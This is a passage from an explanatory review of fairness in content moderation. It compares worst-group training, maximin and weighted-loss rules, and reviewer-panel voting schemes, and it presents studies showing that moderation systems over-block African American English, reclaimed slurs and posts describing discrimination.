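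More recent results are less encouraging. One difficulty is that a high loss can mean either that the model performs badly for a group or that the labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) added random errors to the labels in Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. As the errors increased, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 69.0 to 50.1 percent, while a rival method's fell only from 66.2 to 63.3 percent. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes this kind of weakness to outliers, which tend to dominate the worst case, and mentions a method that discards the examples with the highest losses. That would be risky with harm ratings, because an outlier may be a coded insult that few raters recognised.

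Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 of the same comments using ordinary training, group DRO, and a simpler method that gives rare groups a fixed extra weight. Each group combined the identity that a comment mentions with its label. The model often treated a mention of white people as a sign of toxicity, even in harmless comments. With group DRO, it ranked these harmless comments below toxic comments that mention no identity 87 percent of the time, up from 78 percent. But it became worse at ranking toxic comments that mention white people above harmless comments that mention no identity.

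Group DRO also made more confident mistakes. The share of harmless comments about white people that received a toxicity score above 0.9 rose from 0.5 to 9.3 percent, so a platform that automatically removed everything above 0.9 would wrongly delete almost one in ten of them. With fixed weights, the share was 10.4 percent. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, all three methods had error rates 20 to 22 percentage points higher for comments about white people than for comments that mention no identity. The experiment used one small model and 276 test comments about white people, and group DRO is sensitive to training settings, so a better-tuned version might do better. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that training for the worst group will reduce over-blocking.

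### Groups of comments and groups of people

In all of these experiments, the "worst group" is a group of items. For example, comments that mention Muslims form one group, regardless of who wrote or reads them. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments is usually the lowest accuracy among 16 categories, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

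A low score in one of these categories can mean over-blocking or under-protection. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier did worst on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, getting only 44.0 percent right and wrongly flagging the rest. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained classifier did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, which it tended to miss. The study also tested a correction that, for each of eight identities, was more accurate than the average of three other methods on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. A platform that tracked only worst-group accuracy would not see that it had exchanged one kind of mistake for the other.

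Accuracy also depends on whose labels count as correct. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the majority labels would be 100 percent accurate on every set of comments, including those about the targeted group, and would still fail that group's members on posts A and B.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between replies to predict how much they would like a new one. A method called MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group of people. It then adjusts the chatbot to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot.

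Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, show that this works poorly when the group with the lowest reward is also small, because there is little data to train that group's reward model. In one test, they simulated a majority that liked short film reviews and a minority that mainly liked positive ones. With a minority of 20 percent, the trained model's reviews scored 0.67 by the minority's standards. With a minority of 1 percent, they scored 0.59, compared with 0.81 when the researchers supplied the minority's true preferences. Learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data raised the 1 percent result to 0.69.

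On a second task, explaining mathematics, sharing data helped minorities of 10 percent or less but hurt minorities of 15 and 20 percent. Borrowing information from the majority has the same drawback when a platform estimates a group's share of objectors. The groups in these tests were simulated and differed over style. Real groups that disagree about insults may have less in common to learn from.

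### Rawls's argument and Harsanyi's objection

The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, he imagined people agreeing on the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. The economist Harsanyi (1975) summarises the reasoning in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Any of these people might end up in the worst position, so they would judge each arrangement by how it treats whoever is in that position. This is the maximin principle, so called because it maximises the minimum. In moderation, people who didn't know whether post A would insult them would choose a rule as if it would.

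Harsanyi rejects this. He thinks people behind the veil should assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, and so should choose the arrangement with the best average result. He points out that someone who always planned for the worst could never cross a street. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) answers that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". A person can take ordinary risks with their own life and still think it unfair to impose the worst position on somebody else.

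But Harsanyi also attacks maximin as a standard of fairness. He imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin gives the drug to the second patient, who is worse off whoever gets it. He objects more generally that maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, even when they have very little at stake and everyone else has a great deal.

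Whether this objection applies to moderation depends on what *L_g* includes. A trivial harm can outweigh a large one if *L_g* measures how badly off each group is overall, as Rawls's principle does, but not if it includes only the costs of the decision at hand. Suppose one group already has a disadvantage of 5 points. Keeping a post would cost its members another 0.1, and removing it would cost everyone else 4. The worst-off group is at 5.1 if the post stays and 5 if it is removed, so the rule removes the post, imposing a 4-point loss on everyone else to spare one group a loss of 0.1.

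Counting only the losses the decision itself causes avoids that result, but not every version of the problem. If each member of a small group would lose 2 points from keeping a post, and everyone else would lose 1.9 points each from removing it, the rule still requires removing it, no matter how many other people there are.

Rawls replied to such examples, as Harsanyi quotes him, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. By analogy, a platform might apply it to a whole moderation policy and not to single posts. The two approaches can give different results. Suppose ten similar posts would each harm one group by 1 point if they stay up and another group by 1.1 points if they come down. If the platform applies maximin to one post at a time, it keeps all ten, and the first group bears 10 points of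 harm. If it applies maximin to all ten together, it removes five, so neither group bears more than 5.5 points. This spreads the harm more evenly, but the platform would have no good way to explain to the people who wrote the five removed posts why similar posts stayed up.

Harsanyi argues that scale makes no difference, and that a health service treating hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice as the doctor. He seems right about the conflict between large and small interests, since a policy can impose large losses on many people just as a single decision can. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not about a technical point in decision theory. Rawls models reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi models an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. If Moehler is right, no number of harm ratings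 will settle which of them a platform should follow.

Harsanyi does accept maximin as a useful approximation in practice, partly because it needs less detailed comparisons between people. A platform that uses it has to know which group loses most under each action, but doesn't have to add up everybody's losses.

### Between the average and the worst group

A platform doesn't have to choose between these two positions. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* concludes that the argument for maximin isn't compelling, but that simply adding up welfare is only one of many functions that morality might require people to maximise. One family of rules in between gives larger losses extra weight by raising them to a power. If *s_g* is group *g*'s share of the people affected, the platform chooses the action that minimises

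Σ *s_g* × *L_g*(*a*)^*r*

When *r* is 1, the formula gives the average loss. As *r* increases, the largest losses count for more, and with a very high *r* the formula gives the same action as the worst-group rule.

Suppose two posts each hurt a group that makes up a quarter of the people affected. Leaving the first post up does 4 points of harm to each member of the group, and removing it does 1.5 points to each person outside it. For the second post, the figures are 2 and 1.9.

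| Rule | First post: keep / block | Second post: keep / block |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost (*r* = 1) | 1.0 / 1.1, so keep | 0.5 / 1.4, so keep |
| Average squared cost (*r* = 2) | 4.0 / 1.7, so block | 1.0 / 2.7, so keep |
| Worst group | 4.0 / 1.5, so block | 2.0 / 1.9, so block |

Squaring the costs protects the group from a severe harm without letting a difference of a tenth of a point override three-quarters of the people. Averaging over the worst-off half of the people, a version of CVaR, gives the same answer in both cases. But squaring depends more on the exact size of each group's average cost, because it treats an average of 4 as four times as bad as an average of 2.

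Group size still matters under these rules. If a group makes up a share *s* of the people affected, and only its members suffer when the post stays up and only the others lose when it comes down, blocking requires the harm to each member to exceed the loss to each other person by a factor of

((1 − *s*) / *s*)^(1/*r*)

For a group that makes up a quarter of the people, the factor is 3 with the plain average and about 1.7 with squared costs. For a group that makes up 1 percent, it is 99 with the average, about 10 with squared costs and about 3 when *r* is 4. A platform that finds a factor of 10 too demanding for a very small group could set *r* to 4, which would still keep the second post in the table.

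## Which rules protect targeted groups when tested on real ratings?

Most tests of these rules so far have used invented posts. Chen and Lee tested seven of the rules on 102,463 real comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, using 501,540 ratings from 16,221 people in the United States. Raters scored a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and then chose between "should be allowed", "depends on the context" and "should be removed". Chen and Lee count only "should be removed" as an objection. They apply each rule to the objections and use the toxicity scores to measure how much toxicity remains for each group.

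In their simplest simulation, they draw a pool of 20 people with a chosen demographic mix and collect every comment that at least one of them rated. For each comment, they pick one pool member who rated it and follow that person's recorded answer. They repeat this 2,000 times with new pools. A group's protection is the percentage by which its average toxicity score falls once the removed comments are gone:

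protection = (average score of all comments − average score of surviving comments) / average score of all comments

Only the group's own scores count toward these averages. If women's scores average 1.0 across all comments and 0.85 across those that remain, women's protection is 15 percent. The averages include comments that have nothing to do with the group, so "protection" here means less exposure to whatever the group finds toxic.

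### Gaps under seven rules

Chen and Lee matched their reviewer pools to four populations: US adults, users of the survey site Prolific who said they had done content moderation, Prolific users who had not, and Reddit moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men. With one reviewer per comment, Black users got the least protection of any racial group in all four pools, between 10.6 and 13.5 percent. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users got 9.3 to 11.4 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent for everyone else.

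The other six rules need several people's answers about the same comment. Most comments had only about five ratings, so Chen and Lee trained a model to estimate how people would have answered about comments they hadn't seen. The first two columns of the table give the range of gaps across the four pools, in percentage points. A negative number means Black or LGB users get less protection. The last column shows how far the gap between Black and White users shifts in favor of Black users when the Black share of the pool rises from 10 to 90 percent.

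| Rule | Black minus White | LGB minus non-LGB | Movement in the Black–White gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | −5.4 to −3.8 | −6.4 to −3.9 | 11.4 |
| Majority of 3 | −5.7 to −4.1 | −6.5 to −4.2 | 11.0 |
| Majority of 5 | −5.6 to −4.1 | −6.4 to −4.2 | 10.5 |
| Majority of 10 | −4.6 to −3.4 | −5.1 to −3.3 | 7.9 |
| Majority of 20 | −4.9 to −3.6 | −5.4 to −3.5 | 8.4 |
| At least 4 of 5 | −2.7 to −1.9 | −3.0 to −1.9 | 4.5 |
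| Any of 5 | −12.0 to −6.9 | −15.6 to −7.6 | 32.1 |

Black and LGB users fare worse under every rule. Letting any single reviewer remove a comment (last row) produces gaps about twice as wide as majority rule does, which is surprising because it sounds like a safeguard for minorities.

### Why a veto open to everyone widens the gaps

This is probably partly because most people holding the veto belong to the majority. The general-population pool is 15 percent Black and 6 percent LGB, so a random panel of five includes at least one Black person 56 percent of the time and at least one LGB person only 27 percent of the time. The other panelists have the same veto and use it on the comments they most want removed.

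The any-of-five rule also removes more than the other five-person rules. The more a rule removes, the more it probably matters who sits on the panel. The last column of the table fits this explanation. Changing the Black share of the pool moves the gap by 32 points under any-of-five, but by 10.5 points under majority-of-five and 4.5 points when four of the five have to agree.

Some of the widening may be simple arithmetic. On the same comments, Black respondents' toxicity scores averaged 0.30 points higher than White respondents', and LGB respondents' scores averaged 0.28 points higher than other people's. If the White average is 1.0 and the Black average is 1.3, a rule that lowers both by 0.17 points gives White users 17 percent protection and Black users 13 percent, a gap of 4 points. A stricter rule that lowers both by 0.4 points gives them 40 and 31 percent, a gap of 9 points. These figures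 are invented, but the gaps are close to the real ones, so different starting points might explain a good part of the difference between groups. Black users would still be at a disadvantage, because they would start and finish with more of what they find toxic.

In this example, the stricter rule protects both groups more but also more than doubles the gap between them. Black and LGB users would probably be better off under any-of-five than under majority rule, since any-of-five removes so much more. Chen and Lee's tables can't confirm this, because for the multi-reviewer rules they report gaps and changes, not levels of protection.

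A gap can also narrow because users lose protection. Under any-of-five, the Reddit-matched pool has the narrowest gap between Black and White users, but it gives Black users 1.9 points less protection than the general-population pool does, and White users 4.0 points less. Under majority-of-five, the gap between LGB and non-LGB users is about 2 points narrower with the pool of people who have moderation experience, which is 22 percent LGB, compared with 6 percent in the general population. Almost all of that narrowing comes from non-LGB users losing protection, because LGB users gain only 0.1 points.

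The measure also treats a comment as a failure of protection if a group finds it toxic, even if the group would rather leave it up. Black and LGB respondents' requests for removal followed their own toxicity scores less closely than other people's did. Each extra point of toxicity multiplied the odds of a removal request by a factor about 40 percent smaller for Black respondents than for White respondents. The difference between LGB and non-LGB respondents was almost as large. Members of these groups may therefore be willing to tolerate some of the toxicity they are left with.

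### How much the strict rule removes

Chen and Lee's counts allow a rough estimate of how much speech the any-of-five rule would remove. Raters asked for removal in 15.4 percent of all ratings, so one randomly chosen reviewer per comment would remove roughly that share. But 47,553 comments, or 46 percent, had at least one rater who asked for removal and at least one who opposed it. The any-of-five rule would remove all of these, plus the comments that every rater wanted removed. Even if each disputed comment had drawn only one request for removal, the remaining requests would be enough for only about 6,000 unanimous removals. The rule would therefore remove between 46 and about 52 percent of comments, at least three times as many as a single reviewer would.

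An ordinary platform would lose a much smaller share of its comments, because the people who built the dataset deliberately over-sampled comments that were likely to be toxic, especially those that raters disagreed about. The comparison between rules is therefore more informative than the percentages, and it suggests that any-of-five gains its extra protection by removing far more comments. Requiring four of five has the opposite weakness of removing too little. It has the smallest gaps in the table, but small gaps don't show that a rule protects people, since a rule that removed nothing would have no gaps.

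The results for the multi-reviewer rules also call for caution because they rely on a model's estimates of raters' answers. Given one comment-and-rater pair that led to a removal request and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a model that saw only the text. Its initial estimates shrank the differences between groups on the most toxic comments to about half their real size. Chen and Lee corrected for this, but the final estimates recover only 69 to 81 percent of the real differences, so they may still understate how much the make-up of a panel matters.

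The correction could also shift the results in the opposite direction. It ties each person's estimated answer to the average score their group gave the comment, and for a small group that average is usually one person's score. Only 48 percent of the comments have any rating from a Black respondent, and 12 percent have two or more. The estimates may therefore generalize one Black rater's reaction to other Black raters.

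Figures for small groups, such as Hispanic users, can be unstable. In the main simulation, Hispanic users' protection under the one-reviewer rule fell from 26.6 percent with the general-population pool to about 15 percent with the moderation-experience and Reddit-matched pools. In the comparison of all seven rules, the same change of pool under the same rule lowered it by only 3 to 4 points. The data include only 462 Hispanic respondents, who together rated 12 percent of the comments. The figures for Black and LGB users are based on more ratings, and their disadvantage appears in both versions of the simulation.

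### Giving targeted groups more seats

A platform could protect a targeted group better by recruiting more of its members as reviewers. Chen and Lee find that with one reviewer per comment, LGB users are as well protected as other people when LGB people make up about 40 percent of the reviewer pool. When a majority of five reviewers decides, that share rises to about 70 percent, and Black users need about 60 percent to be as well protected as White users. The share is higher under majority rule because a group's members have to outvote the rest of the panel. A group that makes up 40 percent of the pool holds at least three of the five seats only 32 percent of the time.

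No fixed panel can easily meet both targets. Seventy percent and 60 percent add up to 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of the panel would have to be both Black and LGB, even without targets for women, Muslims or disabled people. To give each group a decisive say where it matters most, a platform would have to vary the panel by comment.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe a system that makes this practical. It works as follows:

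1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would score a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like. The model uses the comment's text, the annotator's demographic groups and the annotator's own earlier ratings.
2. Allocate the seats on a jury, which normally has twelve. A moderator might reserve six for women and three for Black jurors.
3. Randomly pick annotators who fit the seats, predict their scores for the comment, and average them.
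4. Repeat step 3 to get 100 juries with the same allocation, and use the median jury's average as the verdict.

The allocation of jury seats can depend on the comment. For example, women can get half the seats when the comment concerns women. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) describes a parents' forum that reserves eight of its twelve seats for parents. Because the model predicts how each individual would judge the comment, two jurors from the same group can disagree, and the spread of the 100 verdicts shows how much the outcome depends on which individuals fill the seats. The system can also find the smallest change in the allocation that would reverse a decision.

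The predictions are far from perfect, but they are much more accurate than those of an ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for all annotators. On a scale from 0 to 4, they missed individual annotators' scores by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 volunteer moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for a set of sample comments. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. Ten moderators said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about these comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the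 others.

The 14 percent figure shows that the choice of system matters, but not that targeted groups were better protected. It counts both comments that became "toxic" and comments that stopped being "toxic", and Gordon and colleagues did not ask members of the targeted groups which verdicts they preferred. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with how seats were allocated. The ordinary classifier was less accurate even at predicting the average rating of a dataset's own annotators, so replacing it would have changed some verdicts under any allocation. Comparing a jury that had the moderators' seats with one that had the dataset's original mix would have measured the effect of the seats alone.

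Whoever allocates the jury seats has a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They recommend publishing each jury's composition so that the people affected can contest it.

### Can outsiders stand in for members?

Reserving seats would be unnecessary if outsiders could tell what members of a group find harmful. *ModelCitizens* tested this directly with 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to the group.

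Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5 percent of the posts. Group membership can't account for all of this, because any two panels of three people will sometimes disagree. But for several groups the disagreements leaned consistently in one direction, which chance alone would not explain. Outsiders more often saw toxicity where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised. Both errors were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

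This evidence suggests that a panel of outsiders would wrongly remove posts like B, the reclaimed joke, more often than it would wrongly keep posts like A, the coded insult. That seems to conflict with Chen and Lee, whose Black and LGB respondents wanted more comments removed than other people did. But Chen and Lee's respondents said what they themselves wanted removed from a wide range of comments, while the outsiders in *ModelCitizens* guessed how someone else would feel about posts concerning that person's group. The *ModelCitizens* posts also came from a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, which may contain fewer coded insults than real platforms do.

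When raters saw the surrounding conversation, which a language model had written, the two sides disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people but more about posts on the other six groups.

*ModelCitizens* also tested how much the difference matters for training. It trained three copies of the same language model, each on different labels, and scored them against the members' labels on 669 new posts.

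| Labels used for training | Agreement with members |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

Of 669 posts, a model trained only on outsiders' labels classified about 19 fewer correctly than one trained on group members' labels. Training on both groups' labels lowered the number by only about two, too small a difference to be meaningful. Outsiders' ratings are therefore a usable but inferior substitute, and including them does little harm when members supply half of the ratings. In ordinary datasets, members of most groups supply far less than half.

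Political groups are a harder test because each side may have a distorted picture of the other. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected about 20 ratings for each of 2,310 YouTube comments on US cable news. Democrats, Republicans and Independents said whether a comment offended them and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find it. The table uses Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance agreement.

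| Comparison | General comments | Comments on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' guesses about Republicans vs. Republicans' own ratings | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Independents' guesses about Republicans vs. Republicans' own ratings | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| The two sets of guesses about Republicans | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Republicans' guesses about Democrats vs. Democrats' own ratings | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Independents' guesses about Democrats vs. Democrats' own ratings | 0.46 | 0.00 |
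| The two sets of guesses about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 |

On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well with each other about what would offend Democrats, but their guesses matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance. A platform that checked only whether its reviewers agreed would have missed these errors. Shared errors like these undermine Condorcet's argument for majorities.

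The result may not carry over fully to ethnic or sexual minorities. People can misjudge political opponents out of hostility, whereas outsiders usually miss a coded insult because they don't know the code. On comments about guns, the three political groups' own reactions also agreed no better than chance, so the low figures on such topics may partly reflect noisy ratings. Still, Weerasooriya and colleagues give good reason not to accept outsiders' agreement as proof that they understand a group.

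A model might be able to estimate how members of a targeted group would rate a comment, even if outsiders can't. The system in *When the Majority is Wrong* first predicts which group a comment targets and then how members of that group would rate it. Its error in predicting the members' average rating was 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. For comments that members found at least somewhat offensive, both errors were larger, at 0.80 and 0.96 points respectively.

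An error of 0.8 points is large enough to change many decisions near a threshold, and the study warns against letting predictions replace members' own ratings. Its results are also not fully independent of the others, because Chen and Lee, *Jury Learning* and *When the Majority is Wrong* all rely on the same ratings, published by Kumar and colleagues in 2021. Any peculiarity in how those American crowd workers rated comments would affect all three.

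### When members disagree, or nobody knows who the target is

A majority vote among members blocks only post A, but the five members in this example are invented and agree about both the insult and the joke. Members of real groups rarely agree this much, especially about reclaimed language.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about real posts containing slurs that their own communities have partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if the writer belonged to the group and then if the writer did not. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.17 to 0.20 for writers from the group and from −0.06 to 0.25 for outside writers, depending on the slur.

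Some annotators disagreed because they knew different things. Two gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to the singer Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In interviews, annotators also traced their views to upbringing and personal experience with the word. With only 21 annotators, all recruited through organisations for people who work in AI, the study can't show how divided each community is. But if a small and similarly educated sample disagrees this much, a platform can't assume that any few members of a community represent the rest.

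When members of a group disagree, their vote depends on who takes part. If 60 percent of a group would object to an insult, a panel of five randomly chosen members would miss it about a third of the time, and a panel of 25 would miss it 15 percent of the time. These panels are much larger than existing datasets allow. In the dataset Chen and Lee used, only 1.5 percent of comments have ratings from three or more Black respondents, and 3 percent from three or more LGB respondents. A platform that recruited raters at random from the US population would need about 33 people per comment to get five who were Black, so it would have to recruit members of the targeted group directly.

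A close vote within the group may also call for a different response from a unanimous one. If 13 of 25 members object to a post, nearly half of the people with the strongest claim to judge it want it left alone, and removing it outright seems hard to justify on the group's behalf.

Before members can vote, someone has to decide which group a post targets. When *When the Majority is Wrong* tested its system on 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups in 58 percent of them and at least some of the right groups in 81 percent. A platform that relied on this system would send about one comment in five to entirely the wrong people. Race accounted for a third of the targets it missed, and religion for almost a quarter. Letting any rater nominate a target would help with coded insults, since one member who recognises the code could bring in the rest of the group to vote.

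Posts that concern two groups are also difficult. *When the Majority is Wrong* gives the example of a comment claiming that members of one group hurt members of another. If a majority of either group can remove such a comment, one group could suppress the other's account of being attacked.

A members' vote also burdens the people it is supposed to protect. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* recommends that members of targeted communities review posts about them, but warns that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is psychologically harmful. It calls for proper pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support. It also raises the issue of who can legitimately speak for a community, which recruiting a few members doesn't resolve.

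Predictions can reduce this burden without taking the decision away from members. A platform could use a model to find the posts on which members probably disagree with everyone else, and ask members only about those. It could also turn what members have already said into written guidance, so that other reviewers can apply a rule members have explained once. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the rules they found in each group's ratings could help make safety policies more inclusive. The platform would still have to go back to members whenever people invented a new coded insult.

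## Who loses when too much is blocked?

Chen and Lee's any-of-five rule would remove at least three times as many comments as a single reviewer would. Raters disagree about which of those comments should have stayed up, and therefore about how much of this is over-blocking. A platform can't calculate an ordinary false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a system flags, until it has chosen whose ratings determine what is harmless.

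### Three measures of over-blocking

A platform could count how many raters wanted each removed item kept, how many members of the targeted group wanted it kept, or how often it reverses removals on appeal. In the running example, the raters as a whole and the group's members give very different answers. (The table assumes that anyone who didn't object wanted the post kept, though some raters may simply not have cared.)

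| Post, if removed | All raters who did not object | Members who did not object |
|---|---|---|
| A: coded insult | 60% | 0% |
| B: reclaimed joke | 45% | 100% |
| C: policy criticism | 90% | 80% |

Removing the insult looks like a worse mistake than removing the joke if a platform goes by the judgments of all raters. The platform therefore can't use this measure to find out whether most of its raters misread a group's speech.

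Asking members avoids that problem but leaves out everyone else who loses when a post is blocked. Post C's author may be an outsider, and so may many of the readers who wanted to discuss the policy. If a group wanted all criticism of itself removed, this measure would show no over-blocking, no matter how much fair criticism the platform took down.

Appeals come from authors, who know what their posts meant, but the number of reversals also depends on who appeals and who reviews the appeals. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two communities. In the first, 20 percent of authors appeal and reviewers reverse 80 percent of those removals, for a total of 16 reversals. In the second, only 5 percent appeal, and reviewers, who often misread the community's speech, reverse 40 percent, for a total of 2. Someone who counted only reversals would conclude that the platform wrongly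 removed eight times as many posts from the first community as from the second.

People also can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. UMSI's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes a University of Michigan study of marginalized users who believe that platforms quietly limit the reach of their posts. Major platforms have denied doing this or distanced themselves from it. Posts that people decided not to write don't show up in appeals either.

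Measuring only over-blocking can mislead a platform. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. They found that when only false positives are counted, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A system that rarely detects harm in a language may flag very little in it, so its speakers face few wrongful removals but also get little protection.

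### Whose speech gets flagged

Some of the posts that people and algorithms flag are accounts of being mistreated. For *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) had access to millions of posts from a neighborhood-based social network in the United States, and compared posts describing racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Users were more likely to flag the posts about discrimination for removal. So were all five of the widely used moderation algorithms tested, including recent large language models.

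This design doesn't require a correct answer for every post, but it assumes that the two kinds of post are equally acceptable on the whole. Accounts of racism may break rules more often because they repeat a slur or accuse a neighbor, but a platform that removes a post for quoting a slur silences the person it was used against. Some of the people who flag these posts may also understand them and not want to see them.

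With dialect, misreading is a more likely explanation. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English (AAE), which is common among Black Americans but not unique to them. They trained classifiers on two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labelled by crowd workers. The table shows how often each classifier applied its main toxic label to tweets that the crowd workers had labelled differently.

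| Training data and label | AAE tweets | White-aligned English tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These error rates were measured against the crowd workers' labels, and the same results give a reason to doubt those labels. On the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate for AAE (94.3 percent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 percent), even though it misjudged almost half of the AAE tweets labeled inoffensive. That is possible only if the crowd workers labeled about 88 percent or more of the AAE tweets offensive. The share is high partly because the collection's creators searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech. But if the workers mislabeled many of those tweets, the true rate of over-blocking was higher than 46 percent.

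Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave African American authors' tweets an average 20.0 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5 percent for White authors' tweets. Treating this gap as bias assumes that neither group's tweets are really more toxic. Sap and colleagues acknowledge making this kind of assumption about dialects.

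Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while ignoring signs of African American English (AAE), which substantially reduced false positives with little loss of performance. But Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested other tools on YouTube and Twitter posts and two collections of spoken interviews, and found that most were still biased against AAE. Heavy use of AAE could lead a tool to rate a speaker as substantially more toxic than someone talking about nearly the same subject in other English.

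Reclaimed slurs also cause large errors. Sabadin and colleagues describe a test in which four hate-speech detectors correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, though they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. They also describe a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers explained that drag queens use mock rudeness to help one another cope with hostility. Reclaimed slurs seem to cause more errors than queer slang in general. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of such slang, examples with reclaimed slurs were especially likely to be misclassified.

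Whether a slur is acceptable often depends on who wrote it. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues took 109 tweets in which non-binary users had used a slur without apparent malice, and made variants with eight different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5 percent of the resulting tweets harmful if a member of the slur's target group had written them, and 82.4 percent harmful if an outsider had. Some of this gap comes from the annotators' instructions, which counted insulting uses of slurs and several other kinds of attack as harmful only when an outsider wrote them.

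When group members were the authors, GPT-3.5 caught almost all the posts that annotators considered harmful, but only 18 percent of its flags were correct. By a rough calculation from these figures, it wrongly flagged about 80 percent of the harmless posts. The models did even worse on posts with clear signs that a group member had written them, such as the word "us".

In a newer test, Chance and colleagues compared toxicity scores from Google's Perspective with the share of community annotators who would report each post as hate speech. For posts containing the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. Perspective therefore scored these posts much as the annotators would have if outsiders had written them all.

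Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave the same 300 posts to eight AI systems, four of them built for moderation. Community annotators had judged about 59 percent of the posts to be reclaimed uses of slurs. Agreement between each system and the annotators' majority (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system.

These low scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. The annotators agreed no better than chance about whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed, so even an excellent system would have struggled to predict the majority's label. But this disagreement doesn't explain why some systems' mistakes were so one-sided. WildGuard, which developers can use to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

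### How a veto amplifies misreading

Under a veto, an objection from someone who misreads a post counts as much as one from the person the post insults. Lowering the number of objections needed to remove a post means that fewer people have to misread it before it comes down.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues helps show how large this effect could be. Workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also learned its likely dialect, and some received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The first column of figures below shows how often workers found AAE tweets personally offensive. The other columns show what two rules would do if each of five raters independently objected at that rate.

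| What raters knew | Found AAE tweets offensive | Any of 5 blocks | Majority of 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 26.9% | 79% | 12% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 73% | 9% |
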